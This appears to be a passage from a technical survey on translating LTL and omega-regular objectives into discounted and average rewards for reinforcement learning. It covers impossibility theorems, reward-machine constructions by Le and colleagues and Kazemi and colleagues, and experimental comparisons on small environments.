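If the designer also knows that every probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most M, only finitely many environments of a given size are possible. Each has a threshold below 1, and the highest threshold works for all of them. The bound of 1 − 10^(−102) for four states relies on this kind of knowledge.

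Shao and Kwiatkowska list dropping all assumptions about the environment as an open problem. Fixed parameters cannot achieve this, because the slow elevator example rules out every γ below 1 and the worn charger example rules out every ζ. The remaining option is to keep raising the parameters during learning, so that they eventually pass any threshold.

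## The same objectives under average reward

As γ approaches 1, a memoryless policy's expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its limit-average reward, which is its long-run average reward per step. For rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on, this is the value that

(1/t) · E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(t−1)]

approaches as t grows. (If the averages never settle, the definition uses their limit inferior.) Changing the first million rewards has no effect on it, so there is no effective horizon. Average reward is therefore a useful control. If an objective defeats discounted reward but not average reward, discounting is the cause. A failure that persists under average reward must have some other cause.

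### Reachability and safety

Theorem 2 of Alur and colleagues gives a two-state reward machine for reachability, F g. The machine gives a reward of 0 until g first holds and 1 on every later step. A run that reaches g has an average reward of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so a policy's expected average reward equals its probability of satisfying F g. For safety, G g, the machine gives a reward of 1 until the first unsafe step and 0 afterwards.

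Under average reward, jumping in the elevator environment earns p, and waiting earns 1 for every positive h, however slow the elevator is. If the elevator is broken, waiting earns 0. The same machine ranks all policies correctly in every environment. It also handles the two-state environment of Subramani and colleagues, where never leaving home earns 1 and leaving with any positive probability per step earns 0. No discounted return can change discontinuously like this, so discounted reward fails on reachability and safety because of the discounting.

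### Visits that become rarer

A run that visits g only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies GF g, but it has made only 11 visits by step 1,024 and 21 by about step one million. With a reward of 1 per visit, its long-run average reward is 0, the same as for a run that never visits g.

The opposite run, where g fails only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, has an average of 1 but violates FG g. This is a problem for persistence even in the environment with the dock and the floor. A robot that leaves the dock ever more rarely, and heads straight back each time, has the highest possible average, so a policy can be optimal and still fail the objective. This failure comes from averaging, which ignores any set of steps whose frequency shrinks to zero. Under discounting, every departure would lower the return.

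The conflict between frequency and probability also remains. The patrol that charges on every tenth step earns an average reward of 1/10, and the jump that lands half the time earns 1/2, so the robot still jumps.

### A machine that reads only labels

A reward machine can tolerate gaps between visits only up to some length. Suppose it gives 1 on every step for which the last visit was at most nine steps ago. The patrol then averages 1 and correctly beats the jump. But a patrol that charges on every thousandth step earns 10 per 1,000 steps, an average of 0.01, so it loses to a jump with a 2% chance of landing.

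Theorem 3 of Alur and colleagues generalizes this example. For every finite reward machine that reads only labels, there is an environment where some policy with the highest average reward is not optimal for GF g. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1:

1. If g holds forever, a finite machine eventually repeats a cycle of its own states. The same is true if g never holds. An agent may have to choose between any cycle of the first kind and any of the second, so every cycle with g on all steps must have a higher average than every cycle with g on none. There are finitely many cycles, so some ε > 0 separates the two groups.
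2. Take a part of the machine that it can never leave and in which every state is reachable from every other. Without g, the machine settles there into a cycle of k steps with average reward v. From a state on this cycle, a detour that starts with g brings the machine back to the same state after k′ steps.
3. Repeat the cycle m times, then take the detour, and continue like this forever. The label g holds infinitely often, but the average reward is at most v + k′/(mk + k′). For large enough m, this is at most v + ε/2.
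4. Let one action lead to this pattern for certain. Let the other lead with probability p to g forever, and otherwise to a state where g never holds again. The gamble earns at least p(v + ε), which is more than v + ε/2 for p close enough to 1. The agent gambles, although the other action was certain to succeed.

Swapping the labels gives a similar result for FG g. An agent can go around a cycle many times with g holding at every step, take a detour that starts with one step without g, and repeat this pattern forever. Its average reward stays close to that of the cycle alone. It therefore earns a higher average reward than a gamble that leads half the time to the same cycle forever and otherwise to a state without g, but only the gamble can achieve persistence.

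Unlike the theorem about discounted reward, Theorem 3 requires the machine's memory to be finite. With unlimited memory, the designer can express recurrence in every finite environment with one reward, which is 1 at step t if the last visit to g was at most √t steps ago, and 0 otherwise. A run that stops visiting g has an average of 0, so no policy's expected average exceeds its probability of satisfying GF g. In a finite environment, some memoryless policy is optimal for GF g, and long gaps between visits in its successful runs are exponentially unlikely. With probability 1, the gap exceeds √t at only finitely many steps of such a run, so the run's average is 1. A finite label-reading machine fails because the designer must fix its longest allowed gap in advance.

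### Markov rewards that read the state

Theorem 3 left open whether a designer who knows the states could build a suitable machine for each environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* first shows that such a machine would need memory. No Markov reward can express the petrol station objective, even when the probabilities are known, because its optimal policy needs memory. A machine can express it by tracking whether the station has been visited zero times, once, or more than once, and giving a reward of 1 on each step while the count is one.

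For GF g, some memoryless policy is always optimal, but Le and colleagues prove that a Markov reward still isn't enough when the probabilities are unknown. In a version of their example, a robot in a lobby has two options:

- Jumping takes it to a permanent charger with probability p, and otherwise it never charges again.
- Waiting takes it with probability h to a charger that works for one step, after which it returns to the lobby. Otherwise it stays in the lobby.

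Waiting satisfies GF g with probability 1 for every positive h. If p = 1 and h = 0, only jumping succeeds, so the reward per step must be higher at the permanent charger than in the lobby. But if h is tiny and p is slightly less than 1, the robot that waits spends almost all its time in the lobby, so its average reward is close to the lobby reward and jumping has the higher average. A large bonus for the one-step charger doesn't prevent this. If the reward per step is 1 at the permanent charger and 0 in the lobby, and the bonus is 1,000, waiting averages only about 0.1 at h = 0.0001.

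A similar environment shows that average reward cannot express persistence objectives. Suppose a robot can either hold on to a charger with a clamp that slips with probability x per step, climbing straight back after each slip, or jump to a permanent charger, which it reaches with probability 1/2 and otherwise never charges again. At x = 0, holding on always satisfies FG g, so it must earn a higher average reward than jumping. A tiny positive x hardly changes the average for holding on, so the robot still holds on. But it now slips infinitely often and violates FG g with probability 1, while jumping would have satisfied it with probability 1/2.

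### Committing to one accepting loop

Le and colleagues then construct a reward machine that works. They first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In the product of the environment and an automaton for the objective, they look for "accepting simple end components", which can be called accepting loops. An accepting loop is a set of states with one fixed action for each. An agent that follows these actions never leaves the set, keeps returning to every state in it and satisfies the objective. The order of the visits may still be random.

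The machine assigns one loop to each state that belongs to at least one loop. It gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in these states, as long as the agent takes the assigned action. After the agent first deviates, the machine gives 0 forever.

The machine assigns "head for the dock" to the floor and, for example, "stay" to the dock, rather than rewarding the agent merely for being somewhere it could succeed. In the dock-and-floor example, the robot can always succeed, so that simpler reward would let it earn the full amount by staying on the floor forever. With the assigned actions, leaving the dock and returning forever earns an average reward of 0 even though it satisfies GF g, which an optimality-preserving translation allows.

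The ten steps of the patrol form an accepting loop, so the patrol averages 1 and beats the jump. The length of the gaps no longer matters because the reward is for following the loop, not for each visit. With this machine, a robot that leaves the dock ever more rarely averages 0, because it loses all rewards after its first departure. The machine also works for the elevator that may drop the robot down the stairwell, where every discounted reward failed. Waiting earns r, the probability that the elevator takes the robot to the charger, and jumping earns p, so the robot makes the right choice.

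The correctness proof has two halves:

- A policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, because a run has an average of 1 only if it eventually follows an accepting loop forever.
- Any policy can be changed to follow the assigned actions once it reaches a state in some accepting loop. Its average reward is then at least its original satisfaction probability, since almost every successful run reaches such a state.

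The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and every policy that attains this reward is optimal for the objective. The machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

### Remembering the transitions seen so far

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to learn them during the run. Le and colleagues have it record every transition of the product that has occurred so far. At each step, it computes the accepting loops as if no other transitions existed and rewards the agent for following them. The reward stops if the agent deviates from an assigned action, but discovering a new transition makes the agent eligible again, because the loops may have changed.

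The clamps show why this works. Until a flawed clamp slips, the record contains no fall, so holding on looks like an accepting loop and earns 1 per step, possibly for a billion steps. After it slips, the robot is at the bottom of the stairwell and earns 0 forever. The average reward is therefore 1 for a perfect clamp and 0 for a flawed one, and the machine doesn't need to detect the flaw in advance.

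In general, the record can grow only finitely many times. If a run earns 1 on every step from some point on, it repeats the same loop's actions infinitely often. With probability 1, every possible outcome of those actions then occurs, so the loop is accepting. Conversely, an agent that enters an accepting loop and follows it will eventually complete the record for that loop and earn 1 per step from then on.

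This gives an optimality-preserving translation from every ω-regular objective, including GF g and FG g, to limit-average reward. It doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because this machine reads the states and actions themselves, and its size depends on the environment. The product with the machine is also a step-wise reduction that needs no parameter depending on the unknown probabilities, which the elevator example showed is impossible for discounted reward.

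The drawback is that the machine is enormous. Four states and two actions give 32 possible transitions, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible records, before counting the automaton's states. A program only has to store the current record, but a standard learner treats each record as a different state and has to estimate values for every one it encounters.

Le and colleagues also prove that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues proved in their Theorem 8 that this is impossible for reductions from safety to objectives that are insensitive to small errors in the model. Average reward is sensitive to such errors, since a clamp that slips once in a billion steps has an average of 0 instead of 1. The translated objective is still as hard to learn as the original.

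### What "learned in the limit" promises

Most convergence proofs for average-reward learning assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The product with this machine violates that assumption because the record never shrinks. Le and colleagues therefore go back to discounting and raise γ during learning. In round k, they run a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

γ_k = 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

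The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Let Δ be the gap between the best average reward and the next best among memoryless deterministic policies on the product. Once 1 − γ_k times each policy's discounted return is within Δ/4 of its average, and the tolerance is small enough, a nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward has to be exactly optimal for the average. (This requires the PAC algorithm to return deterministic policies, since a randomized one could stay slightly suboptimal.)

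The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some round. Together with the translation, this answers Alur and colleagues' open question of whether any algorithm can learn all LTL objectives in the limit. The impossibility results for discounted reward don't apply, because γ is not fixed.

The theorem doesn't bound when this happens. In the elevator environment with p = 0.9, h = 0.001 and a reward of 1 per step at the charger, waiting has the higher discounted return only if 1/(1 − γ) is above 9,001. Since 1/(1 − γ_k) = k, the algorithm recommends jumping for about 9,000 rounds in a row before it switches permanently to waiting. With an elevator a thousand times slower, the switch would take about nine million rounds. Someone who stops the algorithm after 5,000 identical recommendations can't tell from those recommendations that jumping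 is wrong.

Average reward, like recurrence, is not PAC learnable, so no algorithm can provide a general bound on the number of samples. But Palasamudram and colleagues object that this analysis also gives little insight into convergence, since it relies on discount factors unrelated to the structure of the environment. The guarantee also does not cover how the agent behaves during learning, which takes place in a simulator where a robot that falls down the stairwell can start again.

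### Two persistence objectives joined by "or"

Le and colleagues add memory beyond the objective's automaton. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the automaton's own memory is enough. They call a translation from objective to reward memoryless if the reward depends on the automaton's transitions and on parameters that the designer may tune to the environment, with no further memory. They find that such a translation exists for a single recurrence or persistence objective, but not for Rabin conditions in general, even when each part of the condition is simple.

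A robot that makes trips from a hub to an east or a west wing illustrates the problem. It has to stop visiting at least one wing eventually, so the objective is

FG ¬east or FG ¬west.

An automaton that records only the robot's current location can express this condition. Let A be the total reward for a trip east and back, discounted within the trip if necessary, and let B be the corresponding total for a trip west and back. Always going east and always going west both satisfy the objective, so a reward that ranks policies correctly must have A = B. But then a robot that alternates between the wings forever gets the same return, even though it fails the objective.

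The designer might try to avoid the tie by favoring one wing. This fails too, even if only the optimal policies have to be right. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides which choice the robot has before every trip:

- After heads, it can go west, or take a shuttle that goes to either wing with equal probability.
- After tails, it can go east or take the same shuttle.

Taking the shuttle forever violates the objective with probability 1, and the shuttle earns (A + B)/2 per trip. To make the robot avoid the shuttle, B must be larger than A after heads, and A larger than B after tails. No parameters satisfy both conditions under either discounted or average reward, so discounting is not the cause here.

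Hahn and colleagues prove their result for all types of return under which randomly mixing two optimal memoryless policies gives another optimal policy. They mistakenly count average reward among these. Suppose a robot earns 1 for staying at either of two docks and 0 for moving between them. Always choosing the left dock averages 1 from any start, as does always choosing the right, but choosing a dock at random on each step averages 1/2. The calculation with the two wings doesn't rely on the assumption about mixing, so that example still holds for average reward.

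One more bit of memory solves the problem. If the automaton also records which wing the robot visited last, the objective becomes "change wings only finitely often", which is a single persistence objective. This impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to persistence on its own. But the positive result for persistence allows parameters that depend on the environment, as with ζ in the random stop, so it doesn't give a reward that is correct for all transition probabilities.

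### Environments without dead ends

The examples with jumps all depend on mistakes that the agent can't undo. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies communicating environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It focuses on continuing tasks, where the agent learns over a single lifetime, with no resets after a failure.

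The average-reward results cover absolute liveness objectives. An objective is in this class if some run satisfies it and every satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added. Equivalently, an LTL formula φ is in the class if it is satisfiable and means the same as F φ. Reachability, recurrence and persistence all qualify. Safety doesn't, because adding an unsafe step to the start of a safe run makes the run unsafe.

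In a communicating environment, the best satisfaction probability for such an objective is either 0 or 1, because if success is possible anywhere, the agent can eventually get there. The agent therefore never has to choose between a low chance of frequent visits and a certainty of rare ones, and a reward of 1 per visit is enough to express recurrence under average reward. The same reward also works under discounting, at any γ. The optimal return is positive in every state, so an optimal agent always keeps some chance of another visit and makes infinitely many with probability 1.

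Discounted and average reward can still lead to different choices when the objective is persistence. Suppose a pendulum drops for one step in every hundred, and at the moment of a drop the controller can switch to a steady mode by staying down for two steps instead of one. It can also switch back later, so the environment is communicating. With a reward of 1 per upright step and γ = 0.99, continuing to wobble loses 1/(1 − γ^100) = 1.58 in total, while switching loses 1 + γ = 1.99. Discounting therefore makes the controller wobble forever, which violates the persistence objective. Under average reward, the steady mode earns 1 and wobbling earns 0.99, so every memoryless optimal policy ends up steady.

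More complicated objectives need an automaton, and then the product can have dead ends even if the environment has none. For "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", the automaton has to commit to one option and can't switch later. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its starting state for a negative reward c. Each accepting transition earns 1. Suppose that under every memoryless policy on the product that keeps resetting, resets make up at least a fraction f of all steps. Then any c below −1/f gives all these policies a negative average reward. The remaining memoryless policies reset only finitely often and average at least 0, so an optimal one satisfies the objective whenever that is possible.

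The threshold for c again depends on the unknown environment. The theorem also covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. In a version of the paper's counterexample for FG g, the agent stays in a g-state for one step, leaves and resets, returns for two steps, leaves and resets again, and so on. Its resets become so rare that their effect on the average reward vanishes. It therefore earns the same average reward as an agent that stays forever, but it violates persistence.

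For a suitable c, Kazemi and colleagues can use Differential Q-learning, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward instead of discounting later ones. Because the product is communicating, the algorithm converges without resetting the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to environments that also contain states the agent can visit only temporarily. This extension requires that a satisfying run still satisfy the objective after a finite beginning is removed, which is true of recurrence and persistence.

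They also consider an agent that has to satisfy a recurrence objective while maximizing a separate average reward. In their example, the agent earns 1 per step away from g but has to visit g infinitely often. An optimal policy exists here, unlike in the similar discounted case, but it needs unlimited memory. It stays away for longer and longer periods between visits, which gives an average of exactly 1. An agent that always collects k rewarded steps between visits averages k/(k + 2), so k = 198 brings it within 1% of the optimum with finite memory.

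## What computer experiments show

When the transition probabilities of a finite environment are known, a program called a model checker can compute the exact probability that a policy satisfies the objective. Researchers can therefore hide the transition probabilities from a learning algorithm, let it train, and then measure how good its policy is. These experiments show roughly how close ζ and γ have to be to 1 in particular small environments. In some of them, discounted methods fail badly for reasons that have little to do with discounting.

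### An early dead end and a late loop

Hahn and colleagues' random stop ends a run in success with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition. They tested it on a model called "deferred", which has 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end. Action b leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a loop that satisfies the objective. So b satisfies the objective with probability 1, and a never does.

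For each value of ζ, Q-learning ran for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, and the results were averaged over five runs. At low ζ, the learned policy had a satisfaction probability of 0.5, which jumped to 1 as ζ rose. The estimated score of a kept falling after the jump and reached 0, its true satisfaction probability, at ζ = 0.9999.

A value of 0.5 indicates a tie, not that the learner was right half the time. If two actions have approximately equal estimates, the software chooses between them at random, and the model checker evaluates the mixture.

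In theory there is no tie, since any ζ works when some policy is certain to succeed. To see what goes wrong in practice, suppose that each chain takes 20 steps and that every step in the final loop is an accepting transition. The score is then 1 for b and 1 − ζ^20 for a. The last two columns give the expected number of episodes, out of 20,000, if the agent always makes the same choice.

| ζ | Score of a | Choosing a: episodes that get to the dead end | Choosing b: episodes that end in success |
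|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 2,400 | 20,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 16,400 | 9,100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 20,000 | 120 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00002 | 20,000 | 1 |

At ζ = 0.5 the two scores differ by one part in a million, and Hahn and colleagues attribute the tie to the limits of numerical computation. But the learner also has too little evidence, because the random stop ends nearly every run long before the dead end. Probably none of the 20,000 episodes would reach it. At very high values of ζ, runs last longer but rewards are rare. At ζ = 0.999999, about one episode in the whole experiment would earn a reward.

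This experiment varies ζ and not γ, so it measures how misleading early visits can be. It doesn't test the effect of long delays.

The same paper reports results for 21 models, including both grids on which the Rabin reward failed. The largest has 122 states, and the model checker confirmed the learned satisfaction probability for every model. However, in 19 of the models the best satisfaction probability is 1, and in theory any ζ works for those. Only the other two, with best probabilities of 0.5 and 0.823, could have a threshold for ζ.

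### Two tasks at γ = 0.99999

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme, which uses two discount factors, on a robot in a grid of 20 cells. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They trained it for 100,000 episodes with γ_B = 0.99 in accepting states and γ = 0.99999 elsewhere.

One task was a persistence objective, which required the agent to eventually stay at *a* forever or at *b* forever, and never enter a cell labeled *c*. Each episode started in a random state and lasted 100 steps. From one corner, the shortest route to a safe cell has a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe one. The learned policy takes a longer route and succeeds with probability 1.

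The result is correct, but it is an easy test of γ. Even at γ = 0.99, the safe route would have the higher return unless it took at least 22 steps longer, since 0.99^22 is about 0.8. At γ = 0.99999, it could take about 22,000 steps longer and still have the higher return. A 20-cell grid doesn't come close to that limit.

Q-learning can reach a value near 1 even though the episodes are short. An agent that spends all 100 steps in accepting states collects a return of only 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, but each update adds the estimated value of the next state rather than the rewards collected later in the episode.

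The other task was a recurrence objective in a nursery. The robot has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton has 47 states, the product has 940, and episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The paper shows the learned policy for the four automaton states that the robot visited most, and the moves look right, but it doesn't report a satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues didn't vary γ in either task, but they varied the number of episodes in the persistence task, with 100 repetitions, to measure the error in the estimated probabilities.

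### Lowering γ until learning fails

Shao and Kwiatkowska tested γ more directly, using their example in which one route has nine goal states before a dead end and the other has a gate that opens with probability 0.8. The objective combines persistence (eventually always a) with safety (never c).

Each experiment ran 100 times, with 40,000 training episodes of 100 steps per run. The model checker PRISM evaluated the policies during training. The default settings were a maximum reward of U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and later experiments changed one setting at a time.

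| Setting | Converged to the optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| U = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | yes |
| γ = 0.9 | no |
| γ = 0.995 | yes |
| U = 0.5 | no |
| U = 0.01 | yes |

Delay causes the failure with γ = 0.9 but not the one with U = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the ten unrewarded steps on the correct route reduce its return to at most 0.8 · 0.9^10 = 0.28, so the small early rewards on the other route can match or exceed it. With U = 0.5, the nine goal states before the dead end earn about 90% of the maximum return, while the correct route can earn at most 80% because the gate stays closed one time in five.

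For this environment, a γ of 0.99 is high enough and 0.9 is too low. Shao and Kwiatkowska conclude that loose parameters do no harm. That is true of the values they tried, but a much higher γ would slow learning. They start every estimate at 2U, or 0.2, to encourage exploration. In a dead-end state with one action, the correct value is 0, and each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. With their α of 0.1, halving the estimate takes 693 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 693,000 at γ = 0.99999. The whole experiment has only 4 million steps. Kazemi and colleagues cite such slow convergence as a reason to prefer average reward in tasks that never end.

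Shao and Kwiatkowska also compared their method with three earlier ones. In the gate environment, the random stop with ζ = 0.995 and the two-discount scheme with γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 converged more slowly than theirs. A method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, also run with γ = 0.99, didn't converge to the optimal policy, which Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute to that method's lack of an optimality guarantee. Discounting alone is unlikely to be the reason, because at γ = 0.99 a plain reward of 1 per goal state would give the correct route a return of about 72 and the dead-end route less than 9.

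In the recurrence task, an agent on a slippery frozen lake with 64 cells had to visit one of two camps infinitely often without ever falling into a hole. Each move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. The new method converged after about 150,000 steps when it also used each real step to update the estimates for every automaton state. The three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps. In a larger office environment, the random-stop method again needed the most training. These experiments compare training speed using one choice of parameters per method and task, so a better choice might narrow the gap.

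### One lifetime without resets

Kazemi and colleagues report the most lopsided results against discounted methods. They trained each agent in a single uninterrupted run, and compared their average-reward method with the random stop and the two-discount scheme in ten environments where the agent can reach any state from any other. For each method and environment, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. Both ζ and γ_B ranged from 0.5 to 0.995, and γ from 0.99 to 0.99999.

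In many of the environments, every policy that the two discounted methods learned had a satisfaction probability of 0. The average-reward method reached a probability of 1 in all ten environments, at least for some of its settings.

The lack of resets explains this better than discounting does. After a wrong guess about when g will begin to hold forever, the product can be stuck permanently in a rejecting state, and a learner that never restarts gets no more rewards. The average-reward method avoids this because its agent can reset the automaton.

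When Kazemi and colleagues allowed restarts for the discounted methods only and tuned all the settings by hand, all three methods learned optimal policies in all ten environments. They had chosen the ranges for the random draws by looking for settings that work with restarts, so poor ranges probably don't explain the earlier failures. The table gives training times in seconds for five of the environments, averaged over five runs.

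| Environment | Product states | Average reward | Random stop | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| "adverse" | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| "doublegrid" | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| "busyRingMC4" | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across all ten environments, average reward was the fastest method in three and the slowest in three. It also needed some tuning, since the default penalty of −1 for resetting the automaton was enough in eight environments but the "adverse" environment needed −150.

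The random draws include many values of γ, but the published comparison pools all 200 settings for each method, so it can't separate the effect of γ from the effects of the learning rate, the amount of exploration or ζ.

### Judging an endless task from a finite run

Model checkers only work on finite environments, but Voloshin and colleagues also trained agents in continuous ones. In one, a point has to reach a yellow region and stay there, and in another, a simulated car has to keep driving around a circular track without crashing. They used eventual discounting and compared learning with and without extra training data, which they generated by pretending the automaton had been in a different state. The extra data helped in every environment except the one with the car. They didn't vary the discount factor.

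They describe computing the satisfaction probability in such environments as an open problem, and judge the final policies by whether the agent "qualitatively accomplishes the task". This is reasonable evidence that the car can drive around the track, but weak evidence for recurrence, because a car that crashes on average once in a million laps would look just as good and still fail the objective with probability 1.

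### Keeping the algorithm and changing the environment

In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by fixing the learning algorithm and making the environment slower. The environment was the waiting state from their proof, where one action leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, each with probability p per step. The objective was reachability, which is equivalent to recurrence and persistence in this environment.

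They tried five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated the training until they could precisely estimate how often it produced a policy whose satisfaction probability was within 0.1 of the best possible. With the two-discount scheme, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 at every p as the number of samples grew. But the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate increased steeply as p fell, as their theorem predicts. Other algorithms, and a second environment adapted from Sadigh and colleagues, gave similar results.

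In the waiting state, the wrong action earns nothing at any γ, so discounting can't make the agent prefer it. All the difficulty comes from sampling, and more training eventually removes it. In the slow elevator, however, if the average wait is too long for the discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues used, more training only makes the learner more certain to jump. Their experiments couldn't have revealed this, because the waits that cause it are thousands of steps long and no episode lasted longer than 1,000.
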